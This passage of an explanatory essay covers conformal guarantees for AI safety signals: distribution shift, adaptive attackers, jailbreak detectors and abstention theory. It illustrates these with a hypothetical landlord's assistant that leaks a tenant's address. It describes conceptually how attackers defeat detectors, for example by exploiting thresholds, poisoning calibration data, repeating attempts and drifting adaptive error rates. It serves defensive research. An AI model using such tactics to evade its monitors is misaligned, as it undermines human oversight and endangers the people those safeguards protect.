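Either method could use labels for whether a reply is acceptable instead of whether it is correct. The landlord could have someone judge a few hundred of the assistant's past drafts, far fewer examples than safety training uses, and try to certify a limit on unacceptable replies. But the assistant might then have to withhold many of its replies. If semantic entropy were the signal, it could not withhold the former tenant's address without also withholding the toast.

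## Do the guarantees hold for kinds of input absent from the calibration data?

A conformal guarantee assumes that new inputs and calibration examples are exchangeable, which in practice usually means that they come from the same source. Inputs that safety training does not cover are the least likely to meet this assumption. A kind of request that the developer didn't think of when writing the safety examples is probably missing from the calibration set too.

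### A promise kept on average

The guarantee level is an average over all inputs, so a system could miss every attack in Zulu and still meet it. Smaller groups are even easier to overlook. If 20 of 1,000 requests to the landlord's assistant are about another tenant, and the assistant fails on all 20 and on 30 of the others, it still succeeds 95% of the time.

Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee. A conditional guarantee would hold for each input separately:

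P(success | input = x) ≥ 95% for every x.

### Why no method can promise this for every input

Without assumptions about the data, a useful conditional guarantee is impossible. Lee and Ren (2025) explain the intuition in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*. When inputs vary continuously, the calibration set almost surely doesn't contain the new input, so it provides no direct evidence about that input's right label. Similar inputs don't help either, because the right label could change abruptly from one input to the next.

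*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a short proof that a method can guarantee 95% coverage for an input absent from the calibration data only if its prediction sets for that input include at least 95% of the possible labels on average. Suppose the labels are "answer", "refuse" and "ask the landlord", and the request x₀ never appears in the calibration data. A second world could differ from the real one only at x₀, where each label has a one-third chance of being correct. In that world, a prediction set for x₀ must have at least 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 labels on average to contain the correct label 95% of the time. The calibration data look the same in both worlds, so the method must output sets that large for x₀ in the real world too. It would do as well at x₀ by choosing at random, with all three labels 95% of the time and an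 empty set otherwise.

Strictly, the theorem concerns inputs with a probability of zero, while any particular text has some tiny chance of arriving. That changes very little. If x₀ has probability p and there are n calibration examples, the same argument gives a minimum of 3 × (0.95 − np) labels. For a one-in-a-million request and 1,000 examples, that is 2.847. (A request that arrives every day is different, since the developer can calibrate on it.)

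A natural compromise is to require 95% success in every group that makes up at least 2% of inputs. One way to do this is to raise the overall level to 99.9%. Failures are then at most 0.1% of inputs, which is 5% of a 2% group even if they all fall there. But such a high level causes many false alarms. If the scores of attacks and harmless requests lie three standard deviations apart, going from 95% to 99.9% raises the false-alarm rate from 9% to 54%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) prove in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no method that protects every group of that size can produce substantially smaller prediction sets than this crude one.

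### Groups that somebody has named

The problem becomes manageable when the developer lists the groups beforehand. Separate calibration works if every group has enough examples, but groups can overlap, since a request may be both in Welsh and about another tenant. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handle overlapping groups together. In each named group G, their method's success rate is at least the guarantee level, and it exceeds that level by at most

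(number of groups) / ((n + 1) · P(G)).

This second limit restricts how overcautious the method can be. With ten groups and 999 calibration examples, the excess is at most 2 percentage points for a group that makes up half the traffic. For a group that makes up 2%, the limit is 50 points, which is no restriction, and lowering it to 1 point would take about 50,000 examples. A randomised version of the method achieves the chosen level exactly. The approach also extends to a family of shifts in the mix of inputs.

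This is an improvement for known weak spots, such as rare languages. But somebody has to think of "requests about another tenant" before it can be a named group, and that person could also have added such requests to the safety training.

### How much can a shift cost?

Suppose the calibration examples come from a source P and the new inputs from a source Q. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event:

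TV(P, Q) = sup over S of |P(S) − Q(S)|.

It is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that don't overlap. With a guarantee level γ,

P(success on an input from Q) ≥ γ − TV(P, Q).

In the proof, S is the set of input-label pairs on which the system succeeds once calibration has fixed the threshold. The probability of S can be lower under Q than under P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q.

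Take a detector calibrated to stop 95% of attacks, where 80% of the calibration attacks use role-play and 20% hide the request in an encoding. The last column gives the worst result that could occur if the detector stopped exactly 95% of the original mix:

| New attacks | Total variation distance | Guaranteed share stopped | Worst possible share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% role-play, 20% encoded | 0 | 95% | 95% |
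| 50% role-play, 50% encoded | 0.3 | 65% | 87.5% |
| 72% role-play, 18% encoded, 10% of a new kind | 0.1 | 85% | 85.5% |
| All of a new kind | 1 | None | 0% |

In the second row, the bound is much too pessimistic. In the worst case, all the misses were encoded attacks. These are now 2.5 times as common, so the share missed rises from 5% to 12.5%. In the third row, the bound is nearly exact because the detector could miss every attack of the new kind. When the two sources don't overlap, the guarantee places no limit on the share missed.

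A detector may still work when its guarantee is empty. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) show in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that the guarantee can be based on the distance between the distributions of scores, which is never larger than the distance between the distributions of inputs. Two sets of attacks could have no sentences in common and still produce the same distribution of scores, and the guarantee would then hold in full. But checking whether they do requires examples of the new attacks.

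### Reweighting for a known shift

When the mix of inputs has changed in a known way, calibration can correct for it. The method of Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weights each calibration example by the likelihood ratio

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x),

which is how much more common the input has become. In the second row of the table, encoded attacks have a weight of 50/20 = 2.5 and role-play attacks a weight of 50/80 = 0.625. The method then sets the threshold as usual, except that example i counts for a share

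w(xᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x))

of the total. The remaining share belongs to the new input x, which the method treats as if its score were infinite.

This restores the full guarantee under three conditions. First, the right label for any input must be the same as before, which would not be true if a new privacy law changed what the landlord's assistant may reveal. Second, the developer must know the ratio or estimate it well. Third, every new input must have been possible under the old source.

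Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using an artificial shift in the inputs and a target success rate of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction succeeded 82.2% of the time, and the weighted version 90.8%. When they estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, which requires no labels, the success rate was 91.0%. This is encouraging, but each input was only five numbers. A text embedding can have thousands, which makes the likelihood ratio much harder to estimate.

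Weighting also reduces the effective number of calibration examples, which is roughly

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

In the example with encoded attacks, 100 calibration attacks are as useful as 64 would be without the shift. This loss grows with the size of the shift. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a case where the ratio reaches about 21 in one region, so any bound scaled by the largest ratio is only as tight as it would be with a calibration set about 21 times smaller.

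### Gradual drift

Often the developer knows only that the inputs are changing over time. Barber and colleagues' 2022 method gives older examples less weight, for instance by multiplying the weight by a fixed factor ρ for each step back in time. The guarantee level then falls by at most

Σ wᵢ dᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole sequence of data and the same sequence with example i and the new input swapped. If the examples are independent and the sources of those two are a distance t apart, dᵢ is at most 2t − t².

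Suppose there are 1,000 examples and each step back in time adds 0.001 to t. The formulas then give:

| Factor ρ per step | Largest loss, in percentage points | Effective number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weighting) | 67 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 18 | 199 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 39 |

Reducing the weight of older calibration examples more quickly limits the damage from drift but lowers the effective number of examples, and Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the success rate can vary widely when that number is small. On Australian electricity-use data, the success rate of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while that of the weighted version stayed close to the target.

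Fixed weights do not weaken the guarantee if there was no drift. But when there is drift, the developer has to assume that recent examples resemble the next input, which is hard to verify. For weights that depend on the data, *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) notes that the distances in the bound cannot be computed from a single stream.

### Learning from feedback

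A system that finds out after each input whether it succeeded can adjust as it goes. The rule proposed by Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η · (α − errₜ),

where α is the target error rate, αₜ is the rate used for calibration at step t, η is a step size, and errₜ is 1 after a failure and 0 after a success. With α = 10% and η = 0.005, each failure lowers αₜ by 0.45 percentage points and makes the system more cautious. Each success raises it by 0.05 points.

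Whatever the inputs are, the average error over T steps differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η) / (Tη).

With these settings and a start at α₁ = 10%, that is 181/T, which falls below one percentage point after about 18,100 steps. Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on daily stock volatility. A fixed method failed badly for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one continued to work.

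The guarantee covers only the long-run average failure rate. If every request suddenly belongs to a new kind on which the system fails, and αₜ starts at 10%, it takes 23 failures in a row before αₜ drops below zero and the prediction set includes every label. If the new kind makes up only 5% of requests, the system could fail on all of them indefinitely, as long as it failed on few enough others to keep the average at 10%. Newer versions react faster. In simulations, the method in *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) kept the success rate near 90% after an abrupt change that older versions had trouble with.

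With stock prices, the right answer becomes known every day. For language models, feedback is easiest to get when a program can check the answers. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) studies this setting. It reordered test questions, for example from easy to hard, so that errors became more common later in the stream. On reordered medical questions with a 20% error limit, Learn then Test exceeded the limit in all ten runs. The paper's own method stayed within the limit on all 16 streams of medical and mathematics questions. The landlord's assistant has no program to check its replies, so a person would have to judge them, including those that seemed fine.

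### A kind of input never seen before

None of these repairs yields a useful guarantee for the first input of a new kind. With reweighting, P(x) is zero, so the likelihood ratio is infinite and the new input receives all the weight. The prediction set then includes every label, and the system abstains. That would be the right response, but the system can know that the ratio is infinite only if it has already recognised the input as unfamiliar. With fixed weights, every calibration example is at a distance of 1 from the new input, so the possible loss of coverage is close to 100 percentage points unless all the weights are close to zero, in which case the system abstains on every input. Adjusting the system from feedback can't help with the first input, because the feedback arrives only after the system has acted on it.

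A shift in the inputs can be detectable even when the guarantee fails. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) calibrated models on one security dataset and tested them on another. The guarantee failed, but 96–100% of the prediction sets were empty in all 12 combinations. A set is empty when no label has a high enough probability, which should be rare if the inputs resemble the calibration data, so an operator could notice the shift without labeling the new inputs. This works when the model loses confidence on the new inputs. But the landlord's assistant gives out the address with 97% confidence, so its prediction set would contain "answer" and look normal.

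### Conf-Guard on unseen strategies

How badly a guarantee fails in practice depends on how different the inputs really are from the calibration data. Zhang and colleagues tested this for Conf-Guard, the system that ends a conversation when it detects a jailbreak. They calibrated it on 10 of their 13 attack strategies and tested it on the other three: ActorAttack, Crescendo and Foot in the Door. They used Gemini models and told the target model to comply.

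The guarantee held in most cases but occasionally failed, for example when the underlying classifier was LlamaPromptGuard-2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system can be quite robust to such shifts. This is possibly because a successful jailbreak ends in a harmful response whatever the strategy, so a classifier that scores responses may give similar scores to old and new strategies. LlamaPromptGuard-2 scores only the prompts, where strategies probably differ most.

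The shift was also fairly mild. All 13 strategies work over several turns, and the same model carried them out on the same range of topics. A new strategy from a different attacker could be further from the calibration data, and the theorem's guarantee would not apply to it. Zhang and colleagues list newly developed jailbreaks as one of the two main limitations of their work and leave weighted methods to future work.

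### When the developer causes the shift

The developer can compute the likelihood ratio for one kind of shift. When a new policy replaces an old one, the requests may stay the same while the responses change, and both policies assign known probabilities to every response. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) uses this ratio to limit how far a new policy may depart from one that is already acceptably safe.

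Their method caps the new policy π at β times the safe policy π₀, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1:

π_β(y | x) ∝ min( π(y | x), β · π₀(y | x) ).

Suppose a caller asks for the former tenant's address. The safe policy offers to pass on a message 80% of the time, asks who is calling 19% of the time and gives the address 1% of the time. After further training, the new policy does these things 30%, 40% and 30% of the time. The cap has the following effect:

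| β | Offers to pass on a message | Asks who is calling | Gives the address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 2 | 43% | 54% | 3% |
| 5 | 40% | 53% | 7% |
| 30 | 30% | 40% | 30% |

A small β reproduces the safe policy, and a large one leaves the new policy unchanged. The cap applies to anything the safe policy rarely does, so it limits good new behaviors as well as bad ones. It also keeps the likelihood ratios bounded. To sample from the capped policy, the system can draw a response from the new policy, accept it with probability min(1, β · π₀/π), and draw again if the response is rejected.

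To choose β, the developer needs a record of the safe policy's responses, each with a loss such as 1 for unacceptable and 0 for acceptable. The algorithm starts with a small β and raises it step by step. At each step, it reweights the recorded losses by the ratio of the capped policy to the policy that produced them, and adds an allowance for the worst possible loss on the next response. It stops when the total exceeds the limit α and keeps the last β that passed. The expected loss of the resulting policy is then at most

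α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration example were replaced by another. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 6.9%.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on choosing training data for prediction models in three domains: robot arms, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. It kept violations of an artificial constraint at the 20% limit while the models' predictions improved, sometimes more than they did without the limit. In another experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences for a synthetic problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without a limit, over 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Limits above 60% gave slightly better final results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A 60% limit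 may be acceptable for simulated molecules, but it would be too high for a model handling tenants' addresses.

A third experiment, on medical question answering, used a related method that sets a threshold for removing doubtful claims from finished answers. The method kept the share of false claims within the limit and retained at least as many true claims as Learn then Test did, but the experiment did not involve changing a policy.

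The theorem assumes exact weights, which require too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximated them in their experiments. The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that it holds on average, and they acknowledge that it is less informative about whether a particular action is safe in a particular context. Most importantly for unfamiliar inputs, the requests must keep coming from the same source. If a new kind of caller appears and the safe policy readily gives out addresses to such callers, a new policy that does the same has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the cap does not stop it.

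## Can an attacker who knows the uncertainty signal defeat it?

An attacker deliberately looks for inputs unlike the calibration data, which otherwise usually turn up by accident. An attacker who knows the uncertainty signal can look specifically for inputs on which it fails.

### What attackers know and what they can change

Security researchers start from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, points out that the harm and the way to cause it depend on the setting. For the landlord's assistant, the harm might be a stranger getting a former tenant's address.

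Some attackers know nothing about the signal. Others can learn by trial and error, because they can see its scores or at least notice which requests the assistant passes to the landlord. An attacker with a copy of the whole system can search for weaknesses without anyone seeing the failed attempts. An adaptive attacker knows the defence, including the signal, and chooses inputs accordingly.

A threat model may also limit how far the attacker can change an input x. The usual way is to choose a distance d and a radius r, and to allow any altered input x̃ in the ball

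B(x) = { x̃ : d(x, x̃) ≤ r }.

Researchers commonly let an attacker change each pixel of an image by at most 8/255 of its range, which people hardly notice, but they seldom set any limit on changes to text.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

Suppose a detector flags 99% of the attacks a developer has collected. If the people who wrote those attacks knew nothing about the detector, that figure is an average over inputs that weren't chosen to evade it. But the detector's uncertainty signal is a learned function that makes errors, and an attacker needs only one input that does the harm and also gets a low score. A search for attacks finds inputs that the detector scores too low, just as training a policy against a reward model finds responses that the reward model scores too high.

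A persistent attacker can have a good chance of succeeding even when the average success rate per attempt is low. In November 2026 Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can block an account after the first few, but not when the attacker is searching for a successful attack on a private copy of the model. Gray Swan's attacks also come from public competitions, so the 1.4% does not describe an attacker who studies this model's defences.

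Detectors have a poor record against attackers who study them. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) reports that Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published detectors of altered images in 2017. For language models, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only one that held used ordinary program code to check outgoing replies, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. It presumably held because the test was about leaking known secrets, which code can look for without having to estimate harm. The landlord could use such a check to hold back any reply that contains a former tenant's address, but nobody can write one for harm in general.

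In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000, but broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. These estimates are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert who learns from earlier results could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

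Defences have improved, but the UK AI Security Institute still got past every system it tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests that began in November 2023. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

Researchers cannot easily tell how much such tests prove. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that with image classifiers an algorithm can search efficiently for the most damaging change, so a defence that survives the search has passed a demanding test. With language models, automated search is weak and human experts still find the best attacks. A defence may therefore survive every automated attack but fail against a patient person. The scores can also mislead, because researchers often use another language model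 to judge whether an attack succeeded. If the defence filters outputs with a similar model, it can get a nearly perfect score even though both models miss the same harmful replies.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but argue that worst-case security has barely improved. The two models that withstood FAR.AI's tests are some evidence against this, although FAR.AI says its result does not certify them as secure.

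### Is it easier to detect an attack than to resist it?

Tramèr proved that, for changes of limited size, noticing that something is wrong with an input is harder than it seems, and closer in difficulty to responding correctly to it.

Take a classifier that may also reject an input instead of labelling it. Call this combination D. It is robust at distance ε for an input x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. From D one can build a classifier that resists changes of up to ε/2 and never needs to reject:

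1. Run D on the altered input x̃. If D gives a label, output that label.
2. If D rejects x̃, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̃ for one that D accepts, and output its label.

The search in step 2 always succeeds, because the original x lies within ε/2 of x̃ and D accepts it. Any x′ it finds is also within ε/2 of x̃, and therefore within ε of x. At that distance, D either rejects an input or labels it correctly. D did not reject x′, so its label is correct.

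Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two wrong digits, since two errors can't turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one wrong digit, by choosing the nearer valid message.

The construction also works in reverse. A classifier that resists changes of up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector for changes of up to ε. The detector rejects any input within ε/2 of another input that the classifier labels differently, so it also rejects ordinary inputs that lie close to a boundary between labels.

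Step 2 makes the new classifier impractical, because there are about 2 × 10⁶⁶ ways to replace ten tokens in a 200-token prompt with a vocabulary of 100,000. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a practical detector where no practical classifier exists. But the construction uses D unchanged, so it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers currently lack data more than computing power. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, classifiers trained with the usual method already classify every attacked training image correctly, and it is unclear how more computation would help with new images. If Tramèr is right, a highly robust detector would be as surprising as a highly robust classifier.

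We can therefore quickly check a claimed detector by comparing its accuracy with what the best known classifier achieves against changes half as large. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One detector from 2019 supposedly achieved 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, counting rejected attacks as successes for the defense, while the best classifier reached 30% against changes half as large.

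A detector from 2021 had a false-alarm rate of 20%, missed up to 19% of attacks and misclassified 5% of ordinary images. Even if these errors never overlap, its accuracy under attack would be at least 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56%. The best classifier reached 10% against attacks that could change an image by half as much. The same detector was also claimed to work on handwritten digits, against changes larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An "attack" of that size could have replaced a 3 with a genuine 8.

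Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. When accuracy is mathematically proven, the results for detection and classification match closely. A detector with a proven accuracy of 37% corresponds to a classifier with 39% at half the distance.

Since the theorem holds for any proper measure of distance, it says something about language models that may abstain. Suppose the landlord's assistant behaved well on some request, and either behaved well or abstained on every version of it that differs by up to ten words. With unlimited computing power, somebody could then build an assistant that behaves well on every version that differs by up to five words, without ever abstaining. So abstention doesn't offer a way around the difficulty of robust behaviour, at least as far as data is concerned. (The argument assumes that the same response is right for all those versions,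 which is often false for text.)

### Prediction sets that allow for an attack

Robust conformal prediction extends the conformal guarantee to every change within a stated bound. As Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, define it, the prediction set must contain the correct label y even for the worst altered input:

P( y ∈ C(x̃) for every x̃ in B(x) ) ≥ γ.

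Ordinary conformal prediction includes a label when its score s(x, y) is at most the threshold q. The robust version receives x̃ and can't see the original x, but it knows that x is within r of x̃. It therefore gives each label the benefit of the doubt, and includes y if any input that close to x̃ would give it a score of q or less:

C(x̃) = { y : min over x′ in B(x̃) of s(x′, y) ≤ q }.

Since x is one of the inputs x′, this set contains every label in the ordinary prediction set for x. The original guarantee therefore holds for this set too.

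For a neural network, nobody can compute that minimum exactly. A common solution is to add random noise to the input many times and average the scores, because the average changes slowly as the input changes. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) describes a simple version. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then Φ⁻¹(average score) can change by at most r/σ, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Raising the threshold by r/σ on that scale restores the guarantee.

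In the earlier example of sorting tenants' requests, the threshold admitted every label with a probability of at least 30%. Suppose the same threshold applies to averages over noisy copies, and the averages for one request are 90% for "answer", 8% for "refuse" and 2% for "ask the landlord":

| Size of the allowed change (r/σ) | Lowest average probability that enters the set | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
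| 0 | 30% | Answer |
| 0.5 | 15% | Answer |
| 1 | 6.4% | Answer, refuse |
| 2 | 0.6% | Answer, refuse, ask the landlord |

With an allowed change of 1 or more, the system has to abstain on a request it would otherwise have answered with confidence. More noise reduces r/σ but also blurs the input and makes the model less accurate. Zargarbashi and colleagues use a better bound that can make the sets smaller, based on the whole distribution of the noisy scores instead of only their average. Their method needs thousands of noisy copies of each input to keep the sets small, and for larger changes or higher guarantee levels the sets can end up including every label. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski later got small sets on CIFAR-10 from about 150 copies.

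The bounds in such research are often modest. In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Liu, Cui and colleagues tested three conformal methods, one of them designed for robustness, at the attack strengths that security researchers normally use. The prediction sets still contained the correct label about as often as they should, but only because they contained nearly all of the 10 labels in CIFAR-10 and the 100 in CIFAR-100. On ordinary images, the sets averaged 1.03 and 2.39 labels.

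Training the classifier on attacked images, known as adversarial training, reduced the average set under attack to 2.5 labels on CIFAR-10 and 14.3 on CIFAR-100. A more advanced form of the training produced larger sets on CIFAR-100, averaging 15.3 labels, even though it raised accuracy on attacked images from 24.9% to 27.4%.

When a set contains nearly every label, the system abstains, which may be the right response to an attack. But a threshold loose enough to admit the correct label on attacked images also admits extra labels on ordinary ones, so the system abstains more often on those too. An attacker who wants to overload the people who review abstentions would then have succeeded.

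Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, studied the effect of having the developer attack the calibration examples before setting the threshold. The stronger the developer's attack, the more often the prediction sets contain the correct label. If the real attack is equally strong, calibration and new inputs are exchangeable, so the usual guarantee holds again.

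Developers rarely know how strong the real attack will be, so Qian and Xing ask for a success rate within a band, such as 87–93% for a target of 90%. The range of attack strengths that keeps the rate in the band has a length of about

β / (‖∇f‖ · g),

where β is the tolerance (here 3 percentage points), ‖∇f‖ measures how sharply the model's probabilities react to changes in the input, and g is the density of calibration scores near the threshold. Rehearsing a stronger attack moves this range upwards but doesn't lengthen it. Protection against strong attacks therefore comes with sets that are larger than necessary for weak ones. A model that reacts half as sharply has a range twice as long, other things being equal, and adversarial training also made the sets smaller. The theory assumes small perturbations, so it does not extend to attackers who may rewrite the whole input.

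### Why these bounds fit text poorly

A small change to a photograph of a cat leaves a photograph of a cat, so it makes sense to require the same label for every image that differs only slightly from the original. In text, changing "my address" to "her address" replaces one word and can change the right response from an answer to a refusal, but translating a request into Welsh replaces nearly every word and doesn't change the right response. A limit on the number of changed words that is strict enough to exclude the first change also excludes the translation.

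Rando and colleagues give a more basic reason. Someone attacking an image classifier has to start from a picture of, say, a cat and stay close to it, because calling it a dog is only an error if the picture still shows a cat. Someone trying to get weapon-building instructions from a language model can write anything, because the instructions are harmful whatever the prompt. Some researchers think this makes the defender's task easier, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can be expressed in many ways, some of which look harmless on their own.

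Bounded problems may still be useful for research. Rando and colleagues suggest studying attacks of a fixed length or limited edits to a sentence, because researchers could at least measure progress on them. A guarantee against five changed characters would protect the landlord's assistant from typing errors and some clumsy attackers. Protection against arbitrary prompts requires either a guarantee with no bound on the attacker or a different assumption about who the attackers are.

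### Attackers who learn the threshold

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for Conf-Guard assumes that later attackers come from the same pool as those hired for calibration. It still covers attackers who adapt to the model's replies during a conversation, because the hired attackers did so too.

The attackers in the calibration set could not adapt to the threshold, however, because the developer computes it afterwards from their conversations. Once the system is in use, an attacker can see when a conversation ends, then start a new one and try something else. The new conversation then depends on the threshold, so it is no longer exchangeable with the conversations used to set the threshold. The tests of Conf-Guard used recorded conversations, so they did not include attackers who learn from earlier attempts in this way.

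Suppose the system stops 95% of attacks. If 30% of the attackers who would have failed copy a method that works, the share it stops falls to 0.7 × 95% = 66.5%. This is also the minimum guaranteed by the general bound for shifted inputs, since the total variation distance between the old and new attacks is 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, and 95% − 28.5% = 66.5%. The system usually does better than this minimum when inputs drift by accident, but attackers who copy successful methods push it down to the minimum because every change they make turns a failure into a success.

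The guarantee also applies to a single conversation, but an attacker can hold many. If each attack conversation independently has a 5% chance of succeeding, an attacker who tries 20 has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

A developer could account for repeated attempts by counting attackers instead of conversations. For each candidate threshold, the developer would hire a new group of attackers to try to defeat the running system for, say, a week. By the calculation used in Learn then Test, if none of 45 attackers succeeds, the developer can be 90% confident that at most 5% of such attackers would succeed within a week. This bound allows for anything an attacker can learn alone in that time. It stops being valid when somebody publishes a working method, because later attackers then know more than the hired ones did.

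The developer could also recalibrate on recent attacks. This takes few examples. In one of Conf-Guard's tests, thresholds set using 60 attack conversations gave results very close to those set using 416. But the guarantee for each new threshold covers only the previous round's attackers, who had not yet seen that threshold.

Recent attacks are also a biased sample, because the developer mostly hears about the ones the system stopped. If the developer recalibrates on 999 stopped attacks at a guarantee level of 95%, the new threshold may let 49 of them through. The defence would then become more lenient after every round, and the attacks it missed would never enter the calibration set.

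Attackers can exploit this by supplying some of the data themselves. Zargarbashi and colleagues also have a method for calibration sets in which an attacker may have altered up to k examples. It uses the most cautious threshold that any such alteration could be hiding. With 99 attacks and a guarantee level of 95%, the threshold normally has to stop 95 of them. If an altered example can have any score, allowing for four of them means stopping all 99, and allowing for five means halting every conversation. (The method gives better results when the attacker can change each example only slightly.)

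The adaptive rule by Gibbs and Candès controls only the long-run average error, so it offers little protection against an attacker who can choose when to attack. With a target of 10% and the step size from the earlier example, 200 clumsy attacks in a row, all of them stopped, would raise the system's allowed error rate from 10% to 20%, and the attacker could then make a serious attempt.

Even with honest and complete data, recalibration only moves the threshold. As attackers learn to make their requests look more ordinary, their scores move closer to those of harmless requests. If the gap shrinks from three standard deviations to one, the share of harmless requests flagged in order to stop 95% of attacks rises from 9% to 74%. The guarantee can be valid after every recalibration while the assistant becomes useless to the tenants. The only remedy is a signal that still separates attacks from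 the tenants' requests.

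## Can anything be guaranteed for arbitrary inputs?

Conformal guarantees weaken as new inputs move away from the calibration data, and attackers move them away on purpose. Methods from one branch of learning theory can limit the number of wrong answers on any new inputs, even ones chosen by an attacker who has read the system's code. These methods must let the system abstain, and they need other strong assumptions.

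### One mistake, repeated

Suppose a classifier can abstain, and only one in 5,000 of the answers it gives is wrong. An attacker who finds an input it answers wrongly can send that input a thousand times, making the error rate on the attacker's inputs 100%. Making the classifier more accurate doesn't help as long as one such input remains.

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) tried this attack on SelectiveNet, a leading classifier of this kind, which they had trained to recognise eight handwritten lower-case letters. For each letter, they took one image that a classifier had misread and made 3,000 copies, each with the brightness of one pixel slightly changed. They mixed the copies with an equal number of ordinary letters. SelectiveNet's error rate was 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.8% in the attack. The second figure presumably covers only the copies, since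 half of the mixture was ordinary letters. SelectiveNet abstained on 24% of the mixture, only slightly more than the 21% on ordinary letters.

Each copy looks like a normal letter, but 3,000 copies are suspicious. A system can detect the repetition only if it receives the new inputs together before deciding where to abstain.

### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues built a theory on this idea. Let P be the source of the training inputs and Q any other source. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It then outputs a classifier and the set of inputs on which the classifier will answer. PQ learning requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

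P(abstaining on an input from P) + P(answering wrongly on an input from Q) ≤ ε.

P and Q need not resemble each other, but the theory assumes that one fixed rule gives the right label for every input, old or new, and that this rule belongs to a known class of simple rules. The usual measure of simplicity is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs to which rules in the class can give every combination of labels. Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of 2, because an interval can include both, either or neither of two points, but it can't include the outer two of three points without the middle one.

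Suppose a landlord approves repairs whose cost lies in some range, and the assistant has to learn the range from past decisions. The landlord approved repairs at £60, £90 and £150 and rejected others at £20 and £300. Every range that fits these decisions includes all costs from £60 to £150 and excludes costs of £20 or less and £300 or more. The assistant can therefore avoid all mistakes by abstaining when a repair costs between £20 and £60 or between £150 and £300.

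The problem is harder if the landlord turned down every past request, say at £20, £90, £180 and £300. The approved range could then lie in any of the gaps between those amounts, and abstaining in all of them would mean abstaining on almost everything. The assistant can instead use the new requests to choose where to abstain. If 40 of them fall between £90 and £180 and no other gap has more than two, it can abstain between £90 and £180 and say no everywhere else. It will make at most two mistakes, because the approved range fits inside a single gap.

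The algorithm, Rejectron, does the same for any class of rules:

1. Train a classifier h that gets every training example right.
2. Among the rules that also get every training example right, find the one that disagrees with h on the most new inputs, counting only those that h would still answer.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the new inputs, abstain wherever they differ and go back to step 2.
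4. Otherwise stop, and let h answer the rest.

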